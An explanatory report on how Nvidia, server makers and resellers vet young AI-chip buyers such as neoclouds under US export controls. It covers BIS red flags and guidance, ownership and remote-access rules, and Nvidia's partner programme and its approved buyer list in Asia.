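# How AI chip suppliers and server resellers check that a new buyer is a real business

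## Who sells AI servers, who buys them, and why sellers check

Large AI models run on specialised processors, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those in use. US law forbids sending the most advanced of these chips to China and some other countries without a government licence, so companies that sell the chips, or servers built around them, have to know who is buying. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the seller establishes who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. This is easy when the buyer is Microsoft, but many buyers are companies a few years old with little trading record, and US authorities have described schemes in which shell companies bought chips for China.

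### One order and its three contracts

A young company in Southeast Asia might order a few hundred chips that it plans to rent out. The order may not go to Nvidia, which sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, system integrators, cloud providers and regional partners rather than directly to the companies that use them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*.

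In this case a server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or HPE (the trade calls it an OEM, for original equipment manufacturer) orders chips from Nvidia and builds them into servers. It sells the servers under its own name to a distributor or reseller, which resells them to the young company under a separate contract. Nvidia's contract is with the server maker, and the server maker's is with the distributor, so neither has sold anything to the company that ends up with the machines.

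Two other parties may be involved that none of these contracts covers, the buyer's landlord and the buyer's customers. Young cloud companies often put their servers in data centres run by other companies, so the delivery address can belong to a landlord who took no part in the sale. For example, all the young cloud companies that Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025) names as market leaders have equipment in data centres that Equinix runs. The customers rent the chips over the internet and deal only with the buyer. Export rules focus most on the end user, the party that will run the servers, which may not be the buyer.

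The chain can be shorter, since the largest cloud companies buy directly from Nvidia. It can also be longer. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) acknowledges that many end customers buy through several intermediaries. Two direct customers accounted for 36% of the company's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Most of Nvidia's sales are made through purchase orders, which customers can generally cancel or change with little notice and without penalty.

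Nvidia's chips can end up far from the direct customers that buy them. Nvidia (2026) reported $96.2 billion of revenue for the quarter to 26 July 2026 and attributed $27 billion of it to Taiwan. It sorts revenue by where the direct customer has its headquarters, but the servers may go elsewhere. In a note to its annual accounts, *Segment Information*, the company estimated that 76% of the data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia may still know where a particular order went, but it can't tell from the invoice alone.

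### Why so many buyers are young

The main case is the neocloud, a young company whose chief business is renting out AI chips. Equinix dates the term to late 2024 and lists CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius among its examples. Many neoclouds began as cryptocurrency miners, according to Verdict. CoreWeave started in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, and when the crypto market cooled, firms like it already had the chips and expertise that AI developers wanted.

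In 2023, demand for AI computing outran what Amazon, Microsoft and Google could supply, and start-ups joined waiting lists. This created an opening for new sellers, because anyone who could get chips and a room with enough electricity had customers waiting. Activant Capital's *AI Infrastructure* (2026) puts the cost of renting four servers with Nvidia's H100 chip for a month at nearly $300,000 in that period.

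Investors have since put in large sums. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in August 2026 that venture capital funding for AI had passed $400 billion in the first half of the year, against $265 billion in all of 2025, and that about 70% of it goes on computing, Fortune (2026) reported. Kress has an interest in saying so because Nvidia sells the computing, but the company's sales are consistent with her account. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, customers outside the "hyperscale" group of giant cloud companies bought $47.5 billion of data-centre products, 195% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Hyperscale purchases grew by 71%. The $47.5 billion includes sales to neoclouds, industrial companies and ordinary corporations, many of them long-established, and the neoclouds'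 share is unstated.

A supplier that wanted to deal only with companies of long standing would be turning away a good deal of this business.

### What the chip controls require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has restricted advanced AI chips since October 2022 under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A seller applies for a licence for a particular export, and BIS and other agencies approve or refuse it. Applications for China long faced a presumption of denial. In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips bound for China and Macau to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). The conditions include know-your-customer (KYC) checks by the recipient to keep out unauthorised remote users.

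The countries of most concern make up Country Group D:5. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes them as the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relying on TechCrunch, counts 22 members, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. An interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with their headquarters or parent in the United States.

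Since October 2023, the licence requirement has depended on a buyer's ownership as well as its location. It applies to a buyer anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in a D:5 country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan therefore needs a licence for a server that a Japanese-owned company could buy without one. The paperwork for the two orders could look identical.

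### Will it pay, and is it who it claims to be?

A seller faces two risks with an unfamiliar buyer. Credit risk is the chance that the buyer will not pay. Diversion risk is the chance that the goods will go to a user or country other than the one the buyer declared.

Sellers routinely manage credit risk by taking deposits, setting payment terms and checking bank references. Nvidia lists extended payment terms, customers' bad debts and the availability of credit insurance among the factors that could affect its results. In its August 2026 filing, the company wrote that AI clouds, or neoclouds, currently lack the capacity to raise investment-grade finance, the cheaper kind that lenders reserve for the safest borrowers.

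The tools for managing credit risk do little about diversion. Full payment before delivery removes the seller's credit risk but doesn't show where the servers are going. A front company has good reason to pay promptly, because an unpaid bill brings attention, and it may have rich backers. Tom's Hardware describes a shadow market in China whose buyers pay significant premiums for restricted chips.

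Credit risk concerns the company that owes the seller money, which for Nvidia is usually a large, solvent server maker, while diversion risk concerns whoever ends up with the machines, three contracts away. Credit risk ends once the seller is paid, but the servers can be diverted at any time after delivery, as long as someone wants them.

A buyer's finances alone may not show whether it is a real business. CoreWeave lost $863 million in 2024 and drew 77% of that year's revenue from two customers, Microsoft and Nvidia, S&P Global reported. Nvidia was also its supplier and owned 6% of it. A cautious lender had good reason to hesitate, yet CoreWeave was plainly a working business with real customers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese gaming company, reportedly committed to buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast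 Asia. Its spending made it look like an excellent customer, but US officials noticed that it had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, Tom's Hardware reported. The Singapore government confirmed an investigation. Nvidia has said that it found no evidence of diversion, and the allegations remain unproven.

A buyer's ability to pay reveals even less about it when the supplier helps to provide the money. During 2026 Nvidia began signing agreements under which selected neoclouds buy its equipment and Nvidia commits to renting the capacity, typically for six years, unless the neocloud finds a better-paying customer. These commitments stood at $32 billion in November, alongside $118 billion of guarantees of all kinds, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But 'Disciplined'*. Nvidia presumably vets a company carefully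 before making this commitment, but another seller who checks only that the neocloud can pay is judging Nvidia's finances as much as the neocloud's.

### Operating history

Operating history, meaning proof that a company has really traded, bears on both risks. Audited revenue from customers the seller can telephone shows that a buyer can pay and that it runs a real business, whereas cash in a bank account shows only that it can pay.

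BIS's main document on the subject, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), does not use the term, but much of what the agency tells sellers to look at is evidence of what the term describes.

| Evidence | Where a seller can look | Related item in BIS's 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Company register, business licence | Date of incorporation, with October 2022 as the example; a copy of the licence from new customers |
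| Earlier orders | The seller's own records, other suppliers | Whether the buyer received advanced chips before October 2022, and whether its imports jumped afterwards |
| Customers and trade | Contracts, references, website | Whether the line of business fits the order; little or no presence online |
| Revenue | Audited accounts, tax filings | None |
| Staff | Named employees, payroll records | None |
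| Sites | Leases, power contracts, a visit | A home, law office or virtual office in place of real premises; a data centre without the power, cooling or space |

BIS's omission of revenue and staff is a little surprising, because both are among the more expensive things to fake for long. BIS may have wanted checks that an exporter's shipping department could do without an accountant.

October 2022 appears twice because nobody needed a front company to get round the controls before they existed. A buyer that was already ordering such chips in 2021 probably had its own use for them. But the AI boom began within months of the controls, so the motive for sham buyers and the market for honest ones arose in the same short period. A red flag is a fact about a sale that obliges the seller to ask more before going ahead, and a neocloud founded in 2023 to meet the shortage raises the same one as a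 shell company founded that year.

BIS treats a buyer's newness as a risk in itself. Its January 2025 rule for chip factories, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, refers to "newer customers who may pose a heightened risk of diversion" (Federal Register, 2025). That is reasonable as a statement about averages, but it burdens honest young companies. After reports that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved buyers in parts of Asia, Devroop Dhar of the consultancy Primus Partners told Business Today that the extra paperwork would worry newer and smaller AI companies most, because they need chips quickly and have tight budgets.

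### An idea from banking

The phrase "know your customer" comes from banking. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records that would help investigators trace criminal money, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 led to rules requiring them to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. A 2016 Treasury rule also required banks to identify the people who own a quarter or more of a company that opens an account. All three measures were meant to stop criminals from hiding behind false names or shell companies.

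Banks had to learn early to distinguish between the two risks. A money launderer who deposits a million dollars poses no credit risk, because the bank now owes the launderer money. Lending officers had no reason to object to such a customer, so banks needed a separate check with different questions.

The idea fits chip sales imperfectly. A bank can watch an account for years, see each payment and freeze the balance, but a distributor that has delivered a rack of servers learns nothing more unless the buyer orders again, asks for repairs or allows an inspection.

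### Why the work falls to sellers

Governments could in principle do the checking themselves, and they do some of it for licensed exports, but the seller has to apply for the licence first. Whether BIS sees an order therefore very often depends on a fact that only the seller's KYC checks turn up. Until November 2026, for example, a company in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence if it had no parent in a restricted country. No official reviewed the sale beforehand unless the seller had found such a parent or had some other reason to apply.

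Sellers also have access that officials lack. They have the order, delivery address and buyer's bank details, and a buyer who wants more chips next year has a reason to answer their questions. Once the servers are in another country, American investigators depend on that country's cooperation. According to Tom's Hardware, the government enforces its export rules mainly at sale and shipment, then relies on buyers' declarations and resellers' compliance.

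BIS's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres as well as chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS acted because Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips appeared free to rent them in neighbouring countries. A seller now has to keep records of the KYC checks that a foreign data centre runs on its renters, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

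The government relies on sellers to check buyers, even though sellers earn money when a buyer passes. A distributor that turns away a doubtful buyer loses the sale, possibly to a less careful competitor. Individual employees also have commissions and sales targets. In 2026, prosecutors reportedly charged three Supermicro employees with helping to smuggle Nvidia-powered servers to China through an intermediary in Southeast Asia. The threat of penalties for breaking the export rules gives sellers a reason to check, and how strong that reason is depends on how much the law expects them to find out.

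## What US export rules ask a seller to find out

Under US export law, most of a seller's duty to find out about a buyer comes from one prohibition, which BIS restated in its May 2025 guidance. Nobody may go ahead with a transaction with "knowledge" that a violation of the EAR has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. For example, a server maker breaks the law if it sells to a Japanese-owned company in Tokyo knowing that the company will send the servers on to Shenzhen without a licence, even though an ordinary sale to that company would need no licence. The law has no complete list of facts that a seller must establish about every buyer.

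### What counts as knowing

Under these rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a seller can "know" of a diversion that nobody has admitted to it.

BIS gives sellers practical instructions in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, guidance that dates from 1996 and that BIS prints as part of the EAR. If nothing in the information a company receives looks suspicious, the company can rely on what the customer tells it and has no duty to "go behind" the customer's statements. Once a red flag appears, the company has to ask about the use, the user and the destination, then look at all the information again. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can proceed. If they don't, the company should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS,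 for example in a licence application. A company that ships anyway risks BIS treating it as having had knowledge.

A seller might be tempted to learn as little as possible about a sale, which BIS calls self-blinding. BIS gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods will really go. Such a policy gives no protection, and BIS usually counts it against the company in an enforcement case. BIS can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm, so a company needs a way for salespeople to report doubts to a senior person who can act on them. BIS may regard the lack of one as a form of self-blinding.

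The supplement contains more than two dozen examples of red flags, many of which apply to any kind of goods. In one, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. Others fit AI server sales well, such as when the customer declines routine installation, names a freight forwarder as the final destination, or offers cash for a very expensive item when the terms call for financing. The red flag most relevant to operating history is a customer with "little or no business background". BIS sets no minimum age, revenue or headcount for this, so each seller has to decide what "little" means.

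Since 2022, BIS has added more red flags aimed at chip sales. An order through a distributor is a red flag if the seller can't tell who will finally own or use the goods, which BIS says a seller of advanced computing items would normally know. It is also a red flag if a new customer shares senior managers with an organisation on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations to which controlled goods may not go without a licence. A request to service or upgrade equipment is a red flag if the item needed a licence and probably never had one, so a seller may have to re-examine an old sale when a customer asks for a repair.

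### The May 2025 guidance

In May 2025 BIS published a separate list for AI chips, based on diversion schemes it had identified. The list has eleven red flags and seven recommended checks for dealing with new customers and with companies that rent out computing power, especially those outside a group of countries that cooperate closely with the US on export controls. The table groups the red flags and checks by subject.

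| Subject | Red flags | Recommended checks |
|---|---|---|
| Trading history | No advanced chips before October 2022; a significant increase after that date | Date of incorporation |
| Owners and country | A headquarters or ultimate parent that the seller can't identify; a purchaser in a country that requires a licence; an address shared with, or similar to, that of a party on a US government restricted list | Ownership structure, including the ultimate parent |
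| Premises and public presence | An unknown delivery address; a home address and no other site; an end user at a law office, virtual office or shipping company; little presence online, or suspicious differences between a website's English and other versions | None among the seven, though BIS separately suggests a copy of the business licence |
| Use of the goods | A recipient, such as a mail centre or freight forwarder, whose business gives it no need for many AI chips | Fit between the order and the line of business; a signed end-user certification |
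| Data centre | No confirmation of enough power, cooling or space | A written statement from the data centre; an assessment of whether it can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers |
| The data centre's own customers | No confirmation that users have their headquarters outside China | None among the seven, though BIS separately suggests a written assurance |

For the remaining check, the seller should warn the buyer, before doing any business, that the goods need a licence if they go to China or certain other countries. The seller learns nothing about the buyer this way, but the buyer would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

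The first check BIS lists is the customer's age: "Evaluate the customer's date of incorporation (e.g., incorporation after October 2022)." A seller can look up the date in minutes, but it won't distinguish an honest start-up from a front company.

The red flag for a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022 applies to American customers as well as foreign ones, and it would cover a fifty-year-old bank buying its first AI servers. Under the supplement, a seller may take a customer's word only when there are no red flags, and almost every first-time buyer now raises one.

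BIS also describes what a good customer file would contain. The buyer gives its address, website, line of business and role in the sale, and states whether it will use the goods, hold them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power. A buyer that plans to resell names the next customer. The file also lists the delivery and installation addresses and the headquarters of the buyer, the end user and any ultimate parent. A named person signs to certify the information. The seller should then look for mismatches, such as a telephone number from the wrong country. A refusal to confirm any of these points may be a red flag.

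BIS doesn't ask for the buyer's revenue, accounts or source of funds, so a company could complete the whole file before it had a paying customer. That helps an honest start-up, which has no accounts to show, but it would help a front company just as much. Leaving out the source of funds is harder to explain, because the person paying for a front company's servers may be the person who wants them.

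### Advice and obligation

Much of this is advice. The supplement appears among the regulations, but BIS states in it that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". In the May 2025 document, BIS encourages companies to consider whether to add its suggestions to what they already do. A reseller does not break a rule merely by failing to look up a buyer's incorporation date.

The licence requirements are binding, and so is the ban on going ahead with knowledge of a violation. The advice matters because it makes it harder for a seller to claim plausibly that it missed a warning sign. Before May 2025, a distributor might have argued that a virtual office was normal for a young technology company. That argument is weaker now that BIS has listed virtual offices as a warning sign.

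The same document explains an older "catch-all" control, which can require a licence for a sale that otherwise wouldn't need one. It applies when a seller knows that a cloud company will use the chips to train AI models for a party headquartered in a D:5 country, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. (From here on, "D:5" includes Macau, which the rules treat the same way.) BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for training such models, even if they had not violated any rules. A listing could put a neocloud out of business, because its business depends on buying more chips.

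A seller would rarely know what a customer's customer was training, let alone for which branch of a foreign state, so the catch-all control probably applied to few sales. BIS's later rules depend on facts that are easier to establish, such as who owns the company using the chips and how much computing power it gets.

### A form with 21 questions

BIS itself wrote the vetting questions for foundries, the companies that make chips to other companies' designs, in a January 2025 rule. BIS was worried that a designer might understate a chip's performance to get a restricted chip made, and BIS (2025) reported persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. The rule named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia and Apple. If a designer is not on that list but has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, the foundry must fill in a KYC vetting form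 and report to BIS every quarter.

The form has 21 yes-or-no questions, worded so that "yes" is a bad sign, with a space for how the foundry resolved each one. An unresolved "yes" is a red flag. The questions fall into four parts:

- Seven concern the company's legitimacy. The foundry checks whether the company has a website, whether the website's internet address and the telephone code match its location, whether its email uses its own domain and whether its street address is valid. It also checks whether a supposedly civilian company shares an address with a military site, and whether public records contradict what the company claims about itself.
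- Three compare the company's name, its address and its senior managers with the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with other lists of restricted parties.
- Three extend the search to other companies. The foundry looks for a parent, subsidiary or ultimate owner in a D:5 country or on the screening list, and for any other party to the sale that is based in a D:5 country.
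- Eight cover the order. They ask whether the stated use fits the business and the quantity fits the company's size, whether freight forwarders appear in odd places, whether the company refuses to answer questions about users and uses, and whether invoices name other parties. The last two ask whether the company is paying above the market price and whether money is coming from an unconnected company in a third country.

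A clerk with a web browser and a company register could answer most of these questions in an afternoon, and the form is more likely to catch a careless front company than a careful one. The most searching question is about public records. BIS gives the example of a company that claims to be large while its filings show a handful of employees. Here the foundry checks a claim against something the customer filed for another purpose, possibly years earlier.

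The form has no question about the company's age, which BIS listed first in its guidance to chip sellers four months later. It does cover money, which that guidance leaves out. About the closest BIS comes to asking for the source of funds is mentioning payment from an unknown party in a third country.

A company's history counted for more in the choice of approved designers. BIS and other agencies considered each company's export record, the volume and nature of its trade in chips, and whether it had a "longstanding history" of buying advanced ones. Even an honest new company can't meet that last test, which is presumably why the rule has another route for designers with less of a record.

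The form isn't binding on server makers or resellers, but BIS describes its questions as KYC best practices. It is the most complete official questionnaire a distributor could copy.

### Selling H200 chips to China

When the buyer is openly Chinese, the seller has to find out who will have access to the chips after delivery, rather than uncover a hidden owner. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms for case-by-case review of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Applications that don't meet those terms still face a presumption of denial.

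The policy covers chips with a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP, BIS's measure of computing power, is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little under 16,000.

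For the buyer and its users, the applicant has to:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no barred party will get remote access to them
- obtain a description of the recipient's own KYC procedures and submit it to BIS
- list any intended remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, or that have a parent there
- verify, if the recipient rents out computing power, that neither it nor its users will pass on models trained on the chips to anyone the application doesn't disclose
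- describe the physical security at the site.

Sales to China also may not delay orders for use in the United States, and the computing power shipped to China in a given product may not exceed half of what has gone to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and BIS will routinely check that what applicants certify is accurate.

None of the conditions concerns how long the buyer has existed, its accounts or its revenue. The rule leaves it to the agencies that review each application to judge whether the buyer is a real business, and they can presumably ask for this information.

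The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau, so it excludes chips that reach China from a third country and sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere. For example, a Shanghai company can have its application for H200s considered on its merits, while its Singapore subsidiary faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. BIS seems to have preferred sales it can monitor. The seller still has to trace a foreign buyer's ownership, because a subsidiary abroad has more reason than its parent to hide the connection.

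### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

For about a year, some sellers were unsure whether that ownership rule still applied. It took effect on 17 November 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration merged it, for the most powerful chips, into the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the new requirements, and exporters asked whether it had also dropped the older one.

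In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May 2026, BIS said that the ownership rule still applied, wherever the buyer was. It added that, until further notice, genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

A seller has to trace a buyer's ownership past its immediate parent, because a sale to a Tokyo company whose Japanese parent belongs to a Chinese group still needs a licence.

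### The November 2026 rule

The new rule departs from BIS's 2009 and 2014 advice that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that advice, Chinese companies had appeared free to rent the chips they couldn't buy.

The rule requires a licence, anywhere in the world, when a seller knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from D:5 countries. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, which have about the same TPP, or fewer than a hundred eight-chip servers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this threshold notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without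 a licence as a low-volume order. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so servers providing 12 million TPP draw about a megawatt. BIS's 2025 guidance reserved extra scrutiny for data centres ten times that size.

The count covers the computing power that D:5 companies receive, not the size of the data centre. It includes computing power across "linked data centres", separate sites that share work as a single pool, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings.

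The rule can also cover a data centre whose renter is from a country outside D:5. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it applies if the seller has reason to know that the renter is training models for a D:5 company or supplying models to one. The D:5 company may then be four steps from the server maker, after the distributor, the neocloud and the neocloud's customer.

If a data centre starts to provide computing power above the threshold after delivery, the change counts as a new transfer that needs authorisation, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. A seller that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those used by online shops,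 are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

BIS also maintains that the 2023 ownership rule already covered a sale to a third country if a D:5 company was the indirect purchaser or used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. It advised companies that had broken the rule under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily. National Law Review mocked the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

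A seller needs to know both how much computing power a data centre's Chinese customers receive and what share of the total that is, because a separate test now applies to each and a site can fail either one alone. An operator with 100 H100s that rents 60 to one Chinese company is far below the new threshold of 12 million TPP, but by BIS's reading its chips have needed a licence since 2023. An operator with 10,000 H100s that rents 800 to Chinese companies is over that threshold, even though 800 is far less than half of its chips.

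For the five newly listed countries, which include Singapore and Malaysia, the licence requirement depends on where the goods are going, not on how they will be used. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, where the rule exempts transactions that involve only preapproved companies. In the other five countries, the exemption for American-owned recipients applies only if the supplier sends BIS detailed monthly reports.

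This means a locally owned neocloud in Singapore now needs a licence whatever the KYC checks find, and officials will review the application. So the seller's own judgement matters most when a buyer claims to be American. Falsely claiming to be American is more useful to a front company than it used to be, and sellers have had less practice in checking for it.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. BIS (2026) describes the text as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it. The rule is still in force while BIS takes comments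 until 19 January 2027, and a seller that ignored it because of these doubts would be taking a large risk.

### When a data centre won't show its records

Under the supplement, a seller that sees no red flags generally need not check what a customer tells it, unless the EAR expressly requires it to. The November 2026 rule contains such a requirement. Under its Note 3, as Holland & Knight quotes it, a seller must "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about a foreign data centre's own KYC checks. This must cover whether persons from a D:5 country own or control any of the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight notes that control counts as well as ownership, so a minority shareholder who runs a company could matter.

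Law firms disagree about what follows if the data centre can't or won't supply the information. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale read Note 3 as creating a presumption that the seller has knowledge. Lawyers writing in National Law Review describe the missing information as a red flag that the seller has to resolve before going ahead, and Jones Day calls it a warning sign.

The difference matters most for an honest operator with a reason to refuse. A data centre in Japan may have promised its customers confidentiality, or may not want to give its customer list to a supplier that also sells to its competitors. If the refusal is a red flag, the seller can look for another way to settle the question, such as an independent auditor who sees the list and confirms that D:5 companies receive less than the threshold. If the refusal creates a presumption, the seller is presumed to have known. An auditor's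 letter might rebut that, but the seller would be relying on BIS to agree after the servers had shipped.

The two readings may differ less than they seem to, because BIS already warns in the supplement that a seller who ships with a red flag unexplained risks being found to have had knowledge. On either reading, a seller with no records and no other evidence shouldn't ship without a licence. This affects a neocloud that has never kept KYC records on its renters as much as one that is hiding something, and young companies are the most likely not to have kept them.

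## What Nvidia and the server makers do before a large sale

BIS tells sellers what to look out for but lets them design their own checks, so the checks a young company faces before a large order depend on the policies of Nvidia, a server maker and often a distributor. The companies have published some of those policies, but much of what outsiders know comes from leaks to journalists and an indictment in Taiwan. The table lists, in rough order, the steps a Southeast Asian company would go through to buy a few hundred chips.

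| Step | What the buyer meets | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a seller | Sellers that Nvidia ranks by training and sales | Stated by Nvidia |
| Nvidia's approved list | Visits to its data centre, contract checks, interviews with end users | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Terms for cloud companies | At least 51% of service to go to non-Chinese customers | Reported from unnamed sources; Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it |
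| Terms for official cloud partners | Enrolment in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tracking system | Reported from unnamed sources |
| The server maker's approval | At Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary, approved-buyer status and a signed end-user agreement | Described in a Taiwanese indictment |
| Site inspection | At the same subsidiary, a visit for orders of eight or more servers | Described in a Taiwanese indictment |
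| The reseller's terms | Clauses in which the buyer accepts the export limits | Stated by resellers and distributors |

### Nvidia's partner programme

The Nvidia Partner Network is Nvidia's programme for companies that sell, install or rent out its products. The programme's web page lists 14 types of partner, including distributors and server makers. A solution provider is a reseller that may also assemble the system for the customer, while an Nvidia Cloud Partner mainly sells computing or software as a hosted service. The young company would probably buy from a solution provider, and as a neocloud it might want to become a cloud partner.

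Nvidia divides some types of partner into three tiers. Registered partners invest in Nvidia's sales and technical training and get access to its product, sales and marketing tools. Preferred partners work towards training, revenue and other goals in return for further benefits. Nvidia describes Elite partners only as having the deepest partnership and the highest commitment, and gives no revenue figure for any tier.

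In a January 2022 brochure, Nvidia offered its partners a management team, marketing funds, sales leads, rebates and priority technical support, depending on their type and level. Nvidia later gave Elite solution providers a fixed rebate and improved its quarterly performance bonuses, according to ITPro's *Nvidia bolsters Partner Network following 'exponential growth'*.

The only goals Nvidia names for its partners are training and revenue, and neither concerns whether a partner's customers are real. A reseller close to its revenue goal has an extra reason to accept a doubtful order, because it could lose its tier as well as the profit by refusing. Nvidia has said separately that it requires customers and partners to comply strictly with export restrictions, but the partner programme doesn't visibly reward anyone for doing this well.

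Joining the Nvidia Partner Network (NPN) may not be simple for a newcomer. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How to Become an NPN Partner?*, a company that builds AI products asked where to register and was told that partners have to be invited and can't apply. But the 2022 brochure included a call to "join now", so the rule may have changed or may depend on the type of partner.

A seller could take a neocloud's Nvidia partner status as a sign that Nvidia has dealt with the company before. That is some evidence of operating history, but not of who owns the company or where its chips are. Megaspeed was an Nvidia business partner in the Asia-Pacific region for a time, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA establishes export control committee following Jensen Huang resignation*.

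Nvidia asks for far more when it is going to be the cloud partner's customer. In requirements for AI clouds that it issued in February 2026 and last updated in September, Nvidia (2026) sets out what a partner has to do before Nvidia will rent computing power from it:

- An engineer has to begin investigating a critical fault within 15 minutes, at any hour.
- The service that manages computing clusters has to be available 99.95% of the time.
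- Performance has to come within 5% of a target that Nvidia provides.
- The partner has to report a confirmed security breach within 24 hours.
- An outside auditor has to have assessed the partner's controls on security, availability and confidentiality, in what is known as a SOC 2 report.

Nvidia tests for some of these things itself. Where it has no test, the partner grades itself and a review follows.

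A sham company would struggle to meet these requirements, which include working machines, engineers on shift and an auditor's sign-off. But they don't cover the partner's age, owners or accounts, or how it checks the companies that rent from it, so a well-run data centre with a hidden Chinese parent could satisfy all of them. They are also of little use in judging a first order, because they are written for companies that already have servers to rent out.

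### The approved list for Asia

Before 2026, Nvidia seems to have relied heavily on server makers to look into buyers. In late 2024 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to look into how its products had reached China, and Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. The Information reported this, and the Vietnamese news site Znews relayed it in *Mỹ điều tra chip của Nvidia*. Those checks came after the sale, when the servers were already supposed to be in place.

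Nvidia also had a "no sell" list and added Megaspeed to it in June 2025, according to Engadget. Such a list blocks only the companies on it, while an approved list blocks any company Nvidia hasn't examined.

The Financial Times reported in July 2026, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia had drawn up a list of authorised buyers for Asia. Nvidia had stepped up its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan over the previous few months. More than half of its earlier customers, especially neoclouds, had failed the first review and lost their authorisation, though they could reapply after making changes. These details come from Nair's Reuters summary, *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*, and Reuters could not verify the report. Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, had linked stricter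 checks to the criminal investigations in the United States and Taiwan.

Nvidia's staff now visit customers' data centres, verify their contracts and interview end users, Nair reported. According to *FT*, a summary of the same story in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Nvidia had previously checked only whether customers were following US export rules, and the new checks are meant to establish that customers are real businesses.

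This makes the approved list the closest thing in the industry to a test of operating history. The checks cover evidence of current activity, such as a building with machines in it, signed contracts with customers, and people at those customers who can describe what they use the chips for, so a company founded last year could pass if it had customers. Each check makes up for a weakness in another. A contract is easy to write, but it is harder to arrange for someone at the other company to answer detailed questions about it, and a visit shows whether the site could do the work the contract describes.

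The visits can't establish whether the customer will change afterward. They also provide little information about a company buying its first servers, because it may have an empty hall and no users to interview. Renters tend to commit once they know the chips are coming, but these checks require them to commit before the chips are supplied. Nvidia might accept letters of intent instead, but it hasn't announced that it does.

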